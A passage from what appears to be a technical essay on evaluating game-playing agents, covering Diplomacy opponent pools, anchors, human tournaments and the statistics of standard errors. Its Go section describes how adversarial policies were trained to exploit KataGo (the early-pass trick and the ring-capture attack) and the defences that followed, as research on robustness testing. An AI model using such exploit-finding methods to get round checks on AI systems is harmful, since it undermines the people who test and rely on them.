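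On each turn, Diplodocus computes an equilibrium, assuming that every player wants a high score but is penalized, by varying amounts, for moves unlike a human's. Five of the eight baselines choose their orders in nearly this way. DORA has no such model of human habits, so Diplodocus plausibly predicts these baselines better than DORA does and gives them more useful support.

The effect may not be large, because the baselines can also predict Diplodocus and strong relatives compete for the same points. HedgeBot uses human-trained networks, as six of the baselines do, but scored only about par. This suggests that human training alone isn't enough for a high score in this pool. However, HedgeBot lacks the penalty, so we can't use its score to judge how much a shared search algorithm helps.

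The Hanabi results allow a rough comparison between sharing a training method with the test partners and sharing their data. One agent was trained by the same method as the human-like test partners but on a much smaller set of games. In two-player games with them it averaged 12.8 points, behind four other methods, although in three-player games it did better than every other agent trained on Hanabi. Another agent, trained as a best response to an imitation agent, averaged 19.4 in two-player games when the imitation agent had learned from the small set, and 22.6 when the imitation agent had learned from the full data used to train the test partners. The data seem to have mattered more than the method, at least with two players. Diplodocus probably shares both its training method and its data with its baselines.

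The best defence of the pool is that its designers meant it to be human-like. If people play roughly as these baselines do, predicting them is part of the skill the test should measure, and Diplodocus deserves the points it gains that way. The Diplodocus agents' lead over BRBot and DORA in the later tournament against people supports this reading.

The pool is less suitable for testing breadth. Diplodocus-Low's nine-point lead over DNVI-NPU may partly reflect the choice of baselines, and it could well shrink if the pool had more self-play agents.

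As a first check, the team could use the existing games to compare the lead when many opponents share Diplodocus's search algorithm with the lead when few do. Among 1,000 games per agent, about 680 have a single copy of the tested agent, and roughly 280 of those have three or fewer such opponents. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 34 points, the standard error for the change in the lead would be nearly 4 points. Only a large effect would be detectable, so a proper test needs new games with different baselines.

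### Anchors

An anchor is an opponent that stays the same in every evaluation. It serves a different purpose from Game Arena's anchored Elo scale, which fixes the average rating of a group of models.

Zhang and colleagues use three anchors in their board-game arena. The Random anchor chooses its legal moves at random. The Heuristic anchor follows hand-written rules for each game but picks a random move 10% of the time. The ISMCTS anchor uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search for games with hidden information. Each anchor played 60 matches, six per game, always against two language-model agents. The seats, opponents and starting conditions were the same for all three.

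| Anchor | Opponents outranked, average of ten games | Lowest game | Highest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0% (nine games) | 8.3% (Brass: Birmingham) |
| Heuristic | 10.0% | 0% (four games) | 50.0% (Splendor) |
| ISMCTS | 44.6% | 0% (Wingspan) | 83.3% (Brass: Birmingham) |

The researchers kept these matches out of the main ratings, so the anchors don't affect how the language models rank against one another. But the anchors played very few games. For example, the 83.3% for ISMCTS in Brass: Birmingham means it outranked 10 of 12 opponents.

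An anchor needs to be near the level of the tested agents to measure progress. Playing against Random reveals only complete failure here, whereas ISMCTS is a good match for the models in most of the games. But ISMCTS has a 30-second target per decision as well as a limit of 1,024 simulations, so it might play better on a faster computer. Using a fixed number of simulations with no time limit would keep its strength the same on any computer.

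Ananda Kumar's anchors are a random player and the rule-based bot, and each of the 20 playoff agents played 1,000 games against each. The agents that did best against the bot tended to do worse against the other trained agents (rank correlation about −0.5), although many of the 20 are versions of the same agent and so aren't independent evidence.

An anchor is also less useful when agents have trained against it. Two of the five recipes, A and A-plus, trained against the rule-based bot, and they have the two best average scores against it, 95.4% and 97.3%. Neither trained against the study's two language models, and against those A-plus again came first but A came last. The language-model results are therefore better evidence that A-plus can handle unfamiliar opponents, but a repeat could turn out differently because each recipe had only one random seed.

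### How a fixed pool ages

#### Saturation

A pool stops separating agents once they all do about equally well against it. Wang and colleagues found this in two common Overcooked kitchens, where even plain self-play did well. When they added more recipes to older kitchens, the gaps between methods grew again. Jaśkowski and colleagues warn that better Othello programs may score close to 100% against every random opponent.

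The two-player Hanabi test had limited room for improvement from the start. The best entry on the first leaderboard averaged 21.0 points with the human-like partners, which average 22.8 when they play with each other. The Diplodocus pool has much more room for improvement, because the best agent so far scored 29% and one that won every game would score above 70%.

#### Tuning against known opponents

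Agents can also improve against a public pool in ways that don't carry over to other opponents, as the lower scores against held-out rock-paper-scissors programs showed.

Dizdarević and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping their Hanabi partners private. A team has to register its experiment in advance and then receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. The researchers also released only 3,079 of the roughly 148,000 human games used to build the partners. As a result, outsiders can't study the partners to find out why an agent failed, and the test lasts only as long as somebody runs the server.

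#### Replacing members

Replacing old baselines solves both problems, but new scores can then no longer be compared directly with old ones. No simple conversion is likely to work. HedgeBot's score fell much further than SearchBot's between the two Diplomacy pools, so adding a constant to the new scores would not recover the old ones. The safest approach is to test several agents on both pools before retiring the old one, and to publish both sets of scores side by side.

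### A procedure for choosing the pool

People who disagree about how to turn results into a ranking could still agree on how to collect them:

1. State the aim, list the kinds of opponent it requires and set their weights before any tested agent plays.
2. Collect more candidates than necessary and measure their strength in trial games. Keep several levels around that of the tested agents.
3. Group candidates that share a search algorithm, training data or a training run, and check the groups by comparing moves in the same positions. Divide each group's weight among its members.
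4. Train at least one opponent to exploit each tested agent, and report the result separately from the average.
5. Set aside a few anchors and some private opponents that nobody may train against. Report these scores separately too.
6. Leave copies of the tested agent out of the main average.
7. Save the exact programs, search settings and game rules under a version number. Test several agents on both versions whenever a member changes.
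8. Publish the lineup and scores of every game.

Readers who prefer plain averages can then use the weights from the first step. Others can use the published games to fit ratings or find the opponent an agent does worst against. In two-player games, they are also enough for Nash averaging, provided the baselines play one another.

Applying the third step to the Diplodocus pool and grouping by search algorithm would give one group of five baselines, one group of two and a single best-response agent. Weighting the groups equally would cut the share of seats that go to the five baselines related to Diplodocus from 63% to 33%. The best-response agent would also get 33%, which is a lot for one program. Adding a group of pure imitation agents and a group of DORA agents from separate training runs would bring every group down to 20%.

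## Whether a pool score carries over to people and new opponents

However well an evaluator chooses a pool, the agent will sooner or later play someone outside it. If a share x of its future games are against outsiders, its average score will be

(1 − x) · s + x · t

where s is the pool score and t is the average score against the outsiders. A pool test estimates s. How much it says about t depends on how closely the outsiders resemble the pool.

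Some new opponents resemble the pool's members, such as another program trained on the same human games. The held-out rock-paper-scissors programs also fit this description because they came from the same two competitions as the training opponents, yet the agent's average still fell by more than 40% against them. Other new opponents play unlike any pool member, although nobody designed them with this agent in mind.

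An adversarial opponent is one that somebody chose or trained to beat a particular agent. It can also seek that agent out, and so account for a large share of the agent's games. If a program wins 95% of its pool games but only 3% of its games against an adversarial opponent, it wins 94% overall when that opponent appears in one game in a hundred, and 49% when it appears in half of them.

### The Diplomacy tournament with people

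Bakhtin and colleagues entered four of the ten agents from their AI pool test in a tournament with people. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. The team recruited them through Diplomacy mailing lists and the webDiplomacy site. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the participants knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The team paid them by the hour, not by results, to reduce the risk of collusion.

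Players had five minutes per turn. To keep games to a few hours, each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, rising to 40% in 1913. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, until the team noticed and corrected the error. If those games were spread evenly over the four agents, the mistake should hardly affect their ranking, but up to 40% of the games followed a different ending rule from the one the players had been told.

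The team reported Elo ratings as well as average scores. It used a version of the Elo formula for seven players, in which player i's expected share of the points is

10^((r(i) + b(i))/400) / Σⱼ 10^((r(j) + b(j))/400)

where r is a player's rating and b is the advantage of the country that player has drawn. The fitted advantages run from −43 for England to +59 for France. Among seven equal players, France would therefore average about 20% and England about 11%, so an agent's luck with countries could noticeably affect its plain average over 50 games.

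| Player | Average score | Games | Elo rating | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | −20 | 32 |

The ranks include only the 43 players with at least five games, 39 of whom were people. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but they are unranked because one played two games and the other played one.

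Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. They say the results don't conclusively show that it is better than the best human players, and don't by themselves clearly separate it from BRBot.

Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error of about 5.7 points. Each agent would have to play roughly 390 games for a lead of that size to be twice its standard error. The 14-point lead over DORA is much more secure, with a standard error of 5 points.

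### How well the AI pool predicted the result

In the AI pool, Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Games against people gave the same order, except that Diplodocus-High ranked ahead of Diplodocus-Low. Neither test had enough games to show which of those two was stronger.

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.90, which is encouraging, but four agents are too few to establish how well the pool predicts performance with people. With four agents, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about −0.4 to almost 1, even before allowing for errors in the scores. A random ordering would put both Diplodocus versions on top, BRBot third and DORA last one time in twelve.

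It also leaves out the harder predictions. DNVI-NPU, which learned by self-play from a human start, scored two points more than BRBot in the AI pool but didn't play in the tournament. Correctly ranking two agents with such close scores would be a harder test of the pool than ranking DORA below Diplodocus.

BRBot's result is the least clear. It was ten points behind Diplodocus-High in the AI pool and four points behind in games with people. BRBot learned to play against an imitation of people, and the AI pool contained no pure imitators, so people may make more of the mistakes it trained to exploit. But the standard error of the six-point change is about six points, so chance could explain it.

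A better comparison would need more agents, including several with similar pool scores, and far more human games. The Overcooked comparison in *ZSC-Eval* had a similar limitation.

### Three expert judges

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to judge the agents' play. Each expert received seven games from each agent, one per country, with the agents' identities hidden. No two experts saw the same games.

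All three experts picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low and one chose Diplodocus-High. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High, while another called Diplodocus-Low's play "very weak". With seven games per agent, chance could matter a lot, so the experts may have been reacting to different games as much as applying different standards.

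All three found DORA's play poor. One said it misjudged what people were likely to do, another that it picked fights without the support it needed, and the third that it attacked too many players at once. These criticisms fit the coordination problem that appears when separately trained DORAs play together.

The expert who most admired Diplodocus-Low thought its reasons for changing alliances were predictable and potentially exploitable. The tournament could not measure whether repeat opponents would exploit them, because it was anonymous and nobody could recognise the agent from an earlier game. Anonymity is useful, since players who identified the program might gang up on it. But the 26% was scored against people who didn't know which player they were facing, and regular opponents might do better.

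### SearchBot's games on webDiplomacy

Gray and colleagues had already entered the older agent SearchBot anonymously in 116 games against people on webDiplomacy. Its score averaged 26.6% ± 3.2%, with 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses. The site's rating system, which accounts for the strength of opponents, ranked it 17th of 901 no-press players, in the top 2%.

In the two later AI pools, SearchBot scored 13.4% and then 7%, both below the par score of 14.3%. Those pools contained programs that were stronger opponents than most people on a public website. The low scores therefore imply that SearchBot would struggle on a site where such programs filled many of the seats, but not that it had been overrated against people or would now score below par against them.

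The comparison with DORA is a bigger problem for predicting human results from pool scores. DORA scored 13% in the 2022 AI pool, ahead of SearchBot's 7%, but against people SearchBot scored 26.6% and DORA 13%. The gap of nearly 14 points against people is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the two agents didn't face the same test:

- SearchBot played ordinary users of a website, while DORA played recruits for a tournament that included experts.
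- SearchBot changed during its three months on the site, as the team fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network. The AI pool used the released version.
- Most of SearchBot's games allowed 24 hours per turn, and it typically searched for about 20 minutes. In Gray and colleagues' own games against other programs, it searched for about two.
- Most of the website games split a draw equally among the survivors. With sum-of-squares scoring, which the later tests used, SearchBot's average would have been 30.9% ± 3.5%.

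Any of these could explain part of the reversal, although the change in scoring would make it larger. The best test would be to enter the released SearchBot and DORA in the same human tournament.

### Opponents of an unfamiliar kind

Diplodocus trained with a model of human play, while DORA learned without any human games, so people were an unfamiliar kind of opponent only for DORA. DORA's score against the 2022 AI pool was a good predictor of its score with people because most of the pool's baselines had learned from human games.

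Human-trained agents can fail in the same way against unfamiliar opponents. SearchBot averaged 1.1% when it played alone against six copies of DORA, which had not been trained to beat it. Using six identical opponents exaggerates the effect, but SearchBot still failed almost completely, despite having done well against hundreds of people.

The AI pool and the human tournament both tested Diplodocus against opponents that play more or less like people, so the agreement between their results is little evidence of how it would do among agents that play differently.

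### Trained adversaries in Go

Such failures are harder to find in Go, because it is a two-player zero-sum game in which an agent doesn't have to cooperate with anyone, and the best programs are far stronger than people. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games.

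#### How the attack works

An ordinary Go program improves by playing against itself. The researchers instead had a new network, the attacker, play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must be able to run that network on any position, but it does not need access to the network's weights.

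An attacker that always loses has little to learn from, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more positions per move.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when it could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

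The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer.

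The attacker is a poor Go player. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

#### Why a pool of Go programs wouldn't have shown it

Before the attack, testing KataGo against a pool of every strong Go program available would have measured its skill at ordinary Go, because none of those programs was known to build a game around capturing a ring. Programs such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned by self-play in much the same way as KataGo, and they have the same weakness.

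An evaluator would also have had no reason to add a program that loses to amateurs. If an evaluator had added one, the pool score would still have hidden the problem, because in a pool of 43, winning 3% of games against one opponent instead of 95% lowers the score by only about two points.

Human enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness. Once the attack was known, people could copy it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

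The trained attacker itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A fixed set of adversaries could therefore make one program look much safer than a second simply because the adversaries had trained against the second.

#### Defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new KataGo when KataGo used a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

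Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the mistake.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
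|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table use some form of the ring. The researchers also found an unrelated attack that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

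The nine-round defence matters most for pool testing. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few percent of games, so its average and worst-case scores against a pool of them would have been excellent. But one new attacker won 42% of games against it, and another, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% when the defender searched 512 positions per move. A good result against known adversaries therefore doesn't carry over to new ones, even when they use a variation of the same trick.

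The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, a setting at which the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection is the obstacle, because finding the attacks in their nine-round contest took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

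These 2024 experiments appear to be the latest in which newly trained attackers were tested against a defended Go program. A July 2026 match provides evidence about ordinary play instead. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He planned to avoid fights and secure territory, which is conventional Go.

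The best human player needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo with normal play, while a much weaker player could give it nine stones and win with the ring attack. KataGo's high scores against other programs therefore carry over to people who play normally, but not to people who know its weakness.

### How much a failed attack proves

Two leading human Diplomacy players tried to exploit SearchBot by playing against six copies of it, but they averaged a score of only 5.7% over 35 games. Gray and colleagues' breakdown by country shows that all their points came from the five games they played as France, where they averaged 40%, the equivalent of two outright wins.

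This is good evidence that experts can't easily beat SearchBot by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that it has no serious weakness, because people had played KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. An opponent trained against SearchBot would search for weaknesses more thoroughly, but SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, and Gray and colleagues found that the training would take too much computation. They trained an opponent against a faster imitation instead. SearchBot is probably harder to exploit than the imitation, but we can't tell from that test how much harder.

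Slow agents can therefore look safer than fast ones simply because attacking them takes more computing power. Searches that use less would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent to look for situations where an agent goes wrong. An evaluator who reports that an attack failed should also report how much computing power it used. The ring attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so a search that stopped at 1% might well have missed it.

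## What the standard error covers and what it leaves out

Bakhtin and colleagues report Diplodocus-Low's score against their eight Diplomacy baselines as 29% ± 1%, where the 1% is one standard error. If someone repeated the test many times with new games but the same agents, rules and way of drawing lineups, about 68% of the averages would fall within one standard error of the agent's true average against this pool, and about 95% would fall within two. So 28% to 30% is a 68% confidence interval, and 27% to 31% is a 95% confidence interval.

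The size of the error depends on how much the score varies from game to game. In the tournament with people, each Diplodocus agent had a standard error of 4 points after 50 games, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 32 points for a single game. Taking 30 points gives

30 / √1,000 = 0.95 points for 1,000 games

30 / √50 = 4.2 points for 50 games

Diplodocus-Low scored one point more than Diplodocus-High in the pool test. The errors of two independent scores combine as √(1² + 1²), so the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points and could easily be chance. For a true gap of one point to equal two standard errors, the error of the difference would have to fall to half a point. That takes

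2 · 30² / 0.5² = 7,200 games for each agent.

Even then, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to come out below the true gap as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 14,500 games each.

Checking whether two scores' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating the standard error of the gap between them. Scores of 29% and 26%, each with a standard error of one percentage point, have overlapping 95% intervals (27% to 31% and 24% to 28%), yet the three-point gap is 2.1 times its standard error.

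### Whole games as the unit

The formula assumes independent observations. In the Diplodocus test, the tested agent fills 1.39 seats per game on average, so 1,000 games produce about 1,390 seat scores. Scores from the same game are not independent, because all seven add up to 1. Among seven equally good players, the correlation between any two scores is −1/6, so the average of two copies' scores from one game varies slightly less than the formula assumes. But in a team game, two copies on the same team share one result, and counting it twice makes the average look more certain than it is.

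An evaluator doesn't have to work out these correlations. The bootstrap, a method that estimates error by resampling the data, can handle them automatically:

1. From the n recorded games, draw n at random with replacement. Some games will appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the scores from one game together.
2. Recompute the average or rating from the drawn games.
3. Repeat this several hundred or several thousand times.
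4. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or the range of the middle 95% as a 95% interval.

Plomecka and colleagues use 500 such resamples for the Elo intervals on the Game Arena leaderboard. They resample whole matches separately for each game and each seating order, so every resample has the same number of matches in each seat. They also tried other units:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Mean width of the 95% intervals |
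|---|---|
| Team matches counted as four results each | 12.65 Elo points |
| Whole matches, seating order fixed (the published method) | 13.82 |
| Whole matches, seating order left to chance | 14.60 |
| Groups of matches that share a random seed | 13.82 |

Counting a team match four times makes the average interval about 8% too narrow, although only two of the ten games are team games. For a rating based on a single team game, the interval would be half as wide as it should be.

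Resampling whole games still assumes that the games are independent. Tests with people can violate this assumption when the same person plays many games. In the Diplodocus tournament, for example, two participants each played more than 50 of the 200 games.

### Comparing agents under the same conditions

If two agents each play n games and their scores in matching games have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their averages is

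(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ · σ_A · σ_B) / n

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their single-game scores. A positive correlation makes the comparison more precise. The usual way to create one is to test both agents under the same conditions, with the same seat, opponents and random seed, so that an easy game is easy for both.

In the Diplodocus test, each agent faced its own random lineups. The team could instead have drawn one list of lineups and used it for every agent. Matching only the country each agent played would hardly reduce the number of games needed, because differences between the countries account for at most about 2% of the variance in single-game scores. The choice of opponents probably matters more. If country and opponents together accounted for 10% of the variance, matching both would cut the number of games needed to separate the two Diplodocus agents from 7,200 to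 about 6,500.

Putting both agents in the same game increases the standard error of the difference between their scores, because they compete for the same points. If the agents are equally strong and share every game, their scores have a correlation of −1/6, which makes this standard error 8% larger than the formula for independent scores gives.

Zhang and colleagues matched conditions in this way when they compared two harnesses for Qwen3.8-Max at Splendor. Across the six scenarios, the share of opponents the model outranked was 58.3 percentage points higher with the better harness (95% bootstrap interval 50 to 75).

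That interval looks too narrow for six scenarios. The published figures are consistent with five gains of 50 points and one of 100, and no resample of those six numbers can average less than 50. A sign test is safer with so few scenarios. It calculates the probability that six coin tosses would all land the same way, which is 2 · (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Multiplying by four to account for the study's four comparisons gives a p-value of 0.125.

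### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

Card games allow a stronger form of matching. In duplicate play, two agents play the same deal twice and swap seats in between, so each gets the good cards once.

Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, work out how much this helps. Suppose two equally good agents play deal i, and whoever sits first wins with probability p(i). Over the two mirrored games, the variance of one agent's number of wins is the average over deals of

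2 · p(i) · (1 − p(i))

Duplicate play reduces variance most when the luck of the deal has the most effect on who wins. If every deal is fair, p(i) is always 1/2 and the variance is 0.5, the same as for two unrelated games. If the cards alone determine the winner, p(i) is always 0 or 1, each agent wins one of the two games, and the variance is zero.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran 1,000 games between tree-search players on each of 200 seeds. Each seed fixed every shuffle and dice roll, while the players' own random choices varied.

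| Game | Variance per game, separate deals | Variance per game, mirrored deals | Games saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% |
| Sushi Go | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% |
| Stratego | 0.246 | 0.222 | 10% |
| Dominion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0% |

Goodman and colleagues treat these savings as upper limits. For poker, they list a 95% interval that shrinks from 6.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but the variances in the table imply 4.2 rather than 3.5.

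Measuring p(i) for many deals takes far more games than mirroring saves, but an evaluator doesn't need to know p(i). They can treat each mirrored pair as one observation and compute the standard error over pairs, which captures the benefit of mirroring directly. When Plomecka and colleagues grouped matches by seed, the intervals narrowed by 12% in the bargaining game and by 10% in poker, where a match already spreads the luck over 100 hands.

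Poker researchers also use AIVAT, which corrects each result for luck during the hand. It needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from a given position. Suppose an agent finishes a hand 10 chips ahead. Before the last card, it had a one-in-four chance of getting a helpful card. The value function estimated its winnings at +8 chips with a helpful card and −2 without one, for a weighted average of 0.5. A helpful card came, so luck added 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 chips, and AIVAT records a result of 2.5 instead of 10.

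The correction averages to zero over all the cards that could have been dealt, however bad the value function is, so the long-run average stays correct. A bad value function removes less noise, though, and may add some. AIVAT applies the same correction to the choices of any player whose probabilities are known, such as a program that reports how likely it was to bet, but it can't do this for a human opponent.

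Diplomacy has no cards or dice, so there are no deals to duplicate. A correction for the players' choices could still work, because search agents such as Diplodocus pick their orders at random from probabilities they compute, and their value networks estimate the final score from any position. The evaluator would have to save those probabilities every turn and use extra computing time to evaluate the moves not played.

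### The best, the worst and many comparisons

The largest of several noisy averages tends to be too large. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player's score over a 1,000-round match has a standard deviation of 25.8 points against any opponent. With ten matches per opponent, each average has a standard error of about 8 points. The worst of 43 such averages would be a loss of about 18 points, even though the true loss to every opponent is zero. With 1,000 matches per opponent, the apparent loss would still be about 1.8 points.

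The same bias affects the top of a ranking. If ten equally good agents each had a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. An evaluator can remove the bias by using half of the games to pick the best agent or the worst opponent, and the other half to measure the score.

Comparing many pairs also makes some gaps look significant by chance. The Diplodocus table has ten agents and therefore 45 pairs. If all ten were equally strong, about two pairs would still differ by more than two standard errors. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a gap must then reach about 3.3 standard errors, or 4.6 points. Diplodocus-Low's nine-point lead over DNVI-NPU is well above that threshold. BRBot's three-point lead over DNVI would be significant as a single test but is not after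 the correction.

On the Game Arena leaderboard, the 95% interval for the difference between two models excludes zero for 691 of the 741 pairs. If all the models were equal, about 37 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so most of these differences must be real. But only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking are clearly separated. A single comparison that the evaluator named before the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

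### Opponents as a sample

Every calculation so far treats the pool as fixed. But readers often want to know how an agent would do against a wider class of opponents, and the pool contains just a few examples of that class.

Start with a two-player game. Let θ(j) be the agent's true average score against opponent j. Across the wider class, these averages have a standard deviation of τ. The evaluator draws K opponents at random and plays n games in total, n/K against each. If a single game against a given opponent has standard deviation σ, the measured average against that opponent differs from the average for the whole class for two reasons:

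- The opponent may be unusually easy or hard, which adds variance τ².
- The games may go unusually well or badly, which adds variance σ² / (n/K), or Kσ²/n.

The pool score is the average of K such results. Averaging K independent quantities divides the variance by K, so

variance of the pool score = τ²/K + σ²/n

More games reduce only the second term. If τ is 10 percentage points and K is 8, the first term alone gives a standard error of 10/√8, or 3.5 points. Including the 0.95 points from 1,000 games raises the total to 3.7. On these assumptions, Diplodocus-Low's score for the wider class would be 29% ± 3.7%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 36%.

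The table shows the total standard error, in percentage points, for τ = 10 and σ = 30.

| Opponents | 250 games | 1,000 games | 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Playing 250 games against 32 opponents would be more informative than playing 10,000 against eight. The choice of opponents matters even when τ is small. With eight opponents and 1,000 games, the two terms are equal at τ = 2.7 points.

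In Diplomacy, six other players affect each score. If each opponent changes the score by a fixed amount, θ(j) is the agent's average score against six copies of opponent j. piKL-HedgeBot's five published scores of this kind range from 16.6% to 54.8%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Diplodocus's baselines are more alike than those five opponents, and opponents' effects don't simply add up, so 10 points is only a plausible guess at τ.

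An evaluator can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the average scores against different opponents and subtracting the part due to sampling error. With only eight opponents, the estimate is rough. Even without sampling error, the 95% interval for τ would run from about two thirds of the estimate to twice it.

#### When to leave the opponent term out

The first term doesn't apply if the pool is the target. For example, a team preparing for a tournament against eight known programs wants to know its program's average score against those eight. The term also doesn't apply when a team uses a fixed set of opponents to measure progress from year to year.

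There is also a case in between. If the wider class has only N members, the first term becomes

(τ²/K) · (1 − K/N)

Drawing eight of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs would make the opponent part of the standard error about 10% smaller than the simple formula gives. Testing against all 43 would remove that part.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator drew the opponents at random, but researchers usually use whatever programs they have, often their own earlier agents. If these programs differ systematically from the opponents of interest, the pool score is biased, and neither term in the formula measures that bias.

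#### Related opponents

K related agents carry less information than K independent ones. If the agent's true scores against any two members of the pool have correlation r, the first term becomes

τ² · (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With eight opponents and r = 0.5, the opponents provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and this part of the standard error rises from 3.5 to 7.5 points. Adding more agents of the same family cannot bring it below τ√r, which is 7.1 points here.

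The eight Diplodocus baselines fall into groups of five, two and one by search method. If the members of each group were interchangeable and the groups were independent, the baselines would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent opponents. With τ = 10, the opponent part of the standard error would then be 6.8 points. If the correlation within each group were 0.5 instead, that part would be 5.4 points.

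Comparisons between agents are usually less affected. When every tested agent faces the same pool, τ should be the spread, across opponents, of the difference between the two agents' scores. An opponent that is easy for both agents doesn't add to this spread. Diplodocus-Low's nine-point lead over DNVI-NPU is at least two standard errors unless the spread exceeds about 12 points if the eight baselines are independent, or about 6 points if they are worth only 2.1 independent baselines. The 6-point limit is low enough to leave some doubt about whether the lead would hold across a wider class of opponents.

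#### Games as a sample

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark with several games. Zhang and colleagues resample whole matches 5,000 times within each of their ten games but keep the set of games fixed. GPT-5.6-Sol's average scores with its two harnesses differ by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −8.6 to 9.3, so even for these ten games it is unclear which harness scores higher.

For a claim about strategy board games in general, the games are a sample too. Their published scores are enough to see how much this matters:

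| Agent | Average over ten games | Lowest and highest game | Standard error, games fixed | Standard error from the spread across games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code | 70.2% | 37.5% and 91.7% | 2.9 points | 6.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with DSH | 60.4% | 58.3% and 66.7% | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

For Qwen3.8-Max, treating the games as a sample more than doubles the standard error. With only ten games, the 95% interval widens from the published 64.5–75.7% to roughly 56–84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-game scores vary less than they should from chance alone with 12 appearances per game, so the best estimate of τ is zero and 3.4 points is the more trustworthy standard error.

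Individual games also have too few matches for a reliable ranking. When the researchers split each game's 48 matches into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.47. In Splendor it was 0.18, close to no agreement.

### Training runs and harnesses

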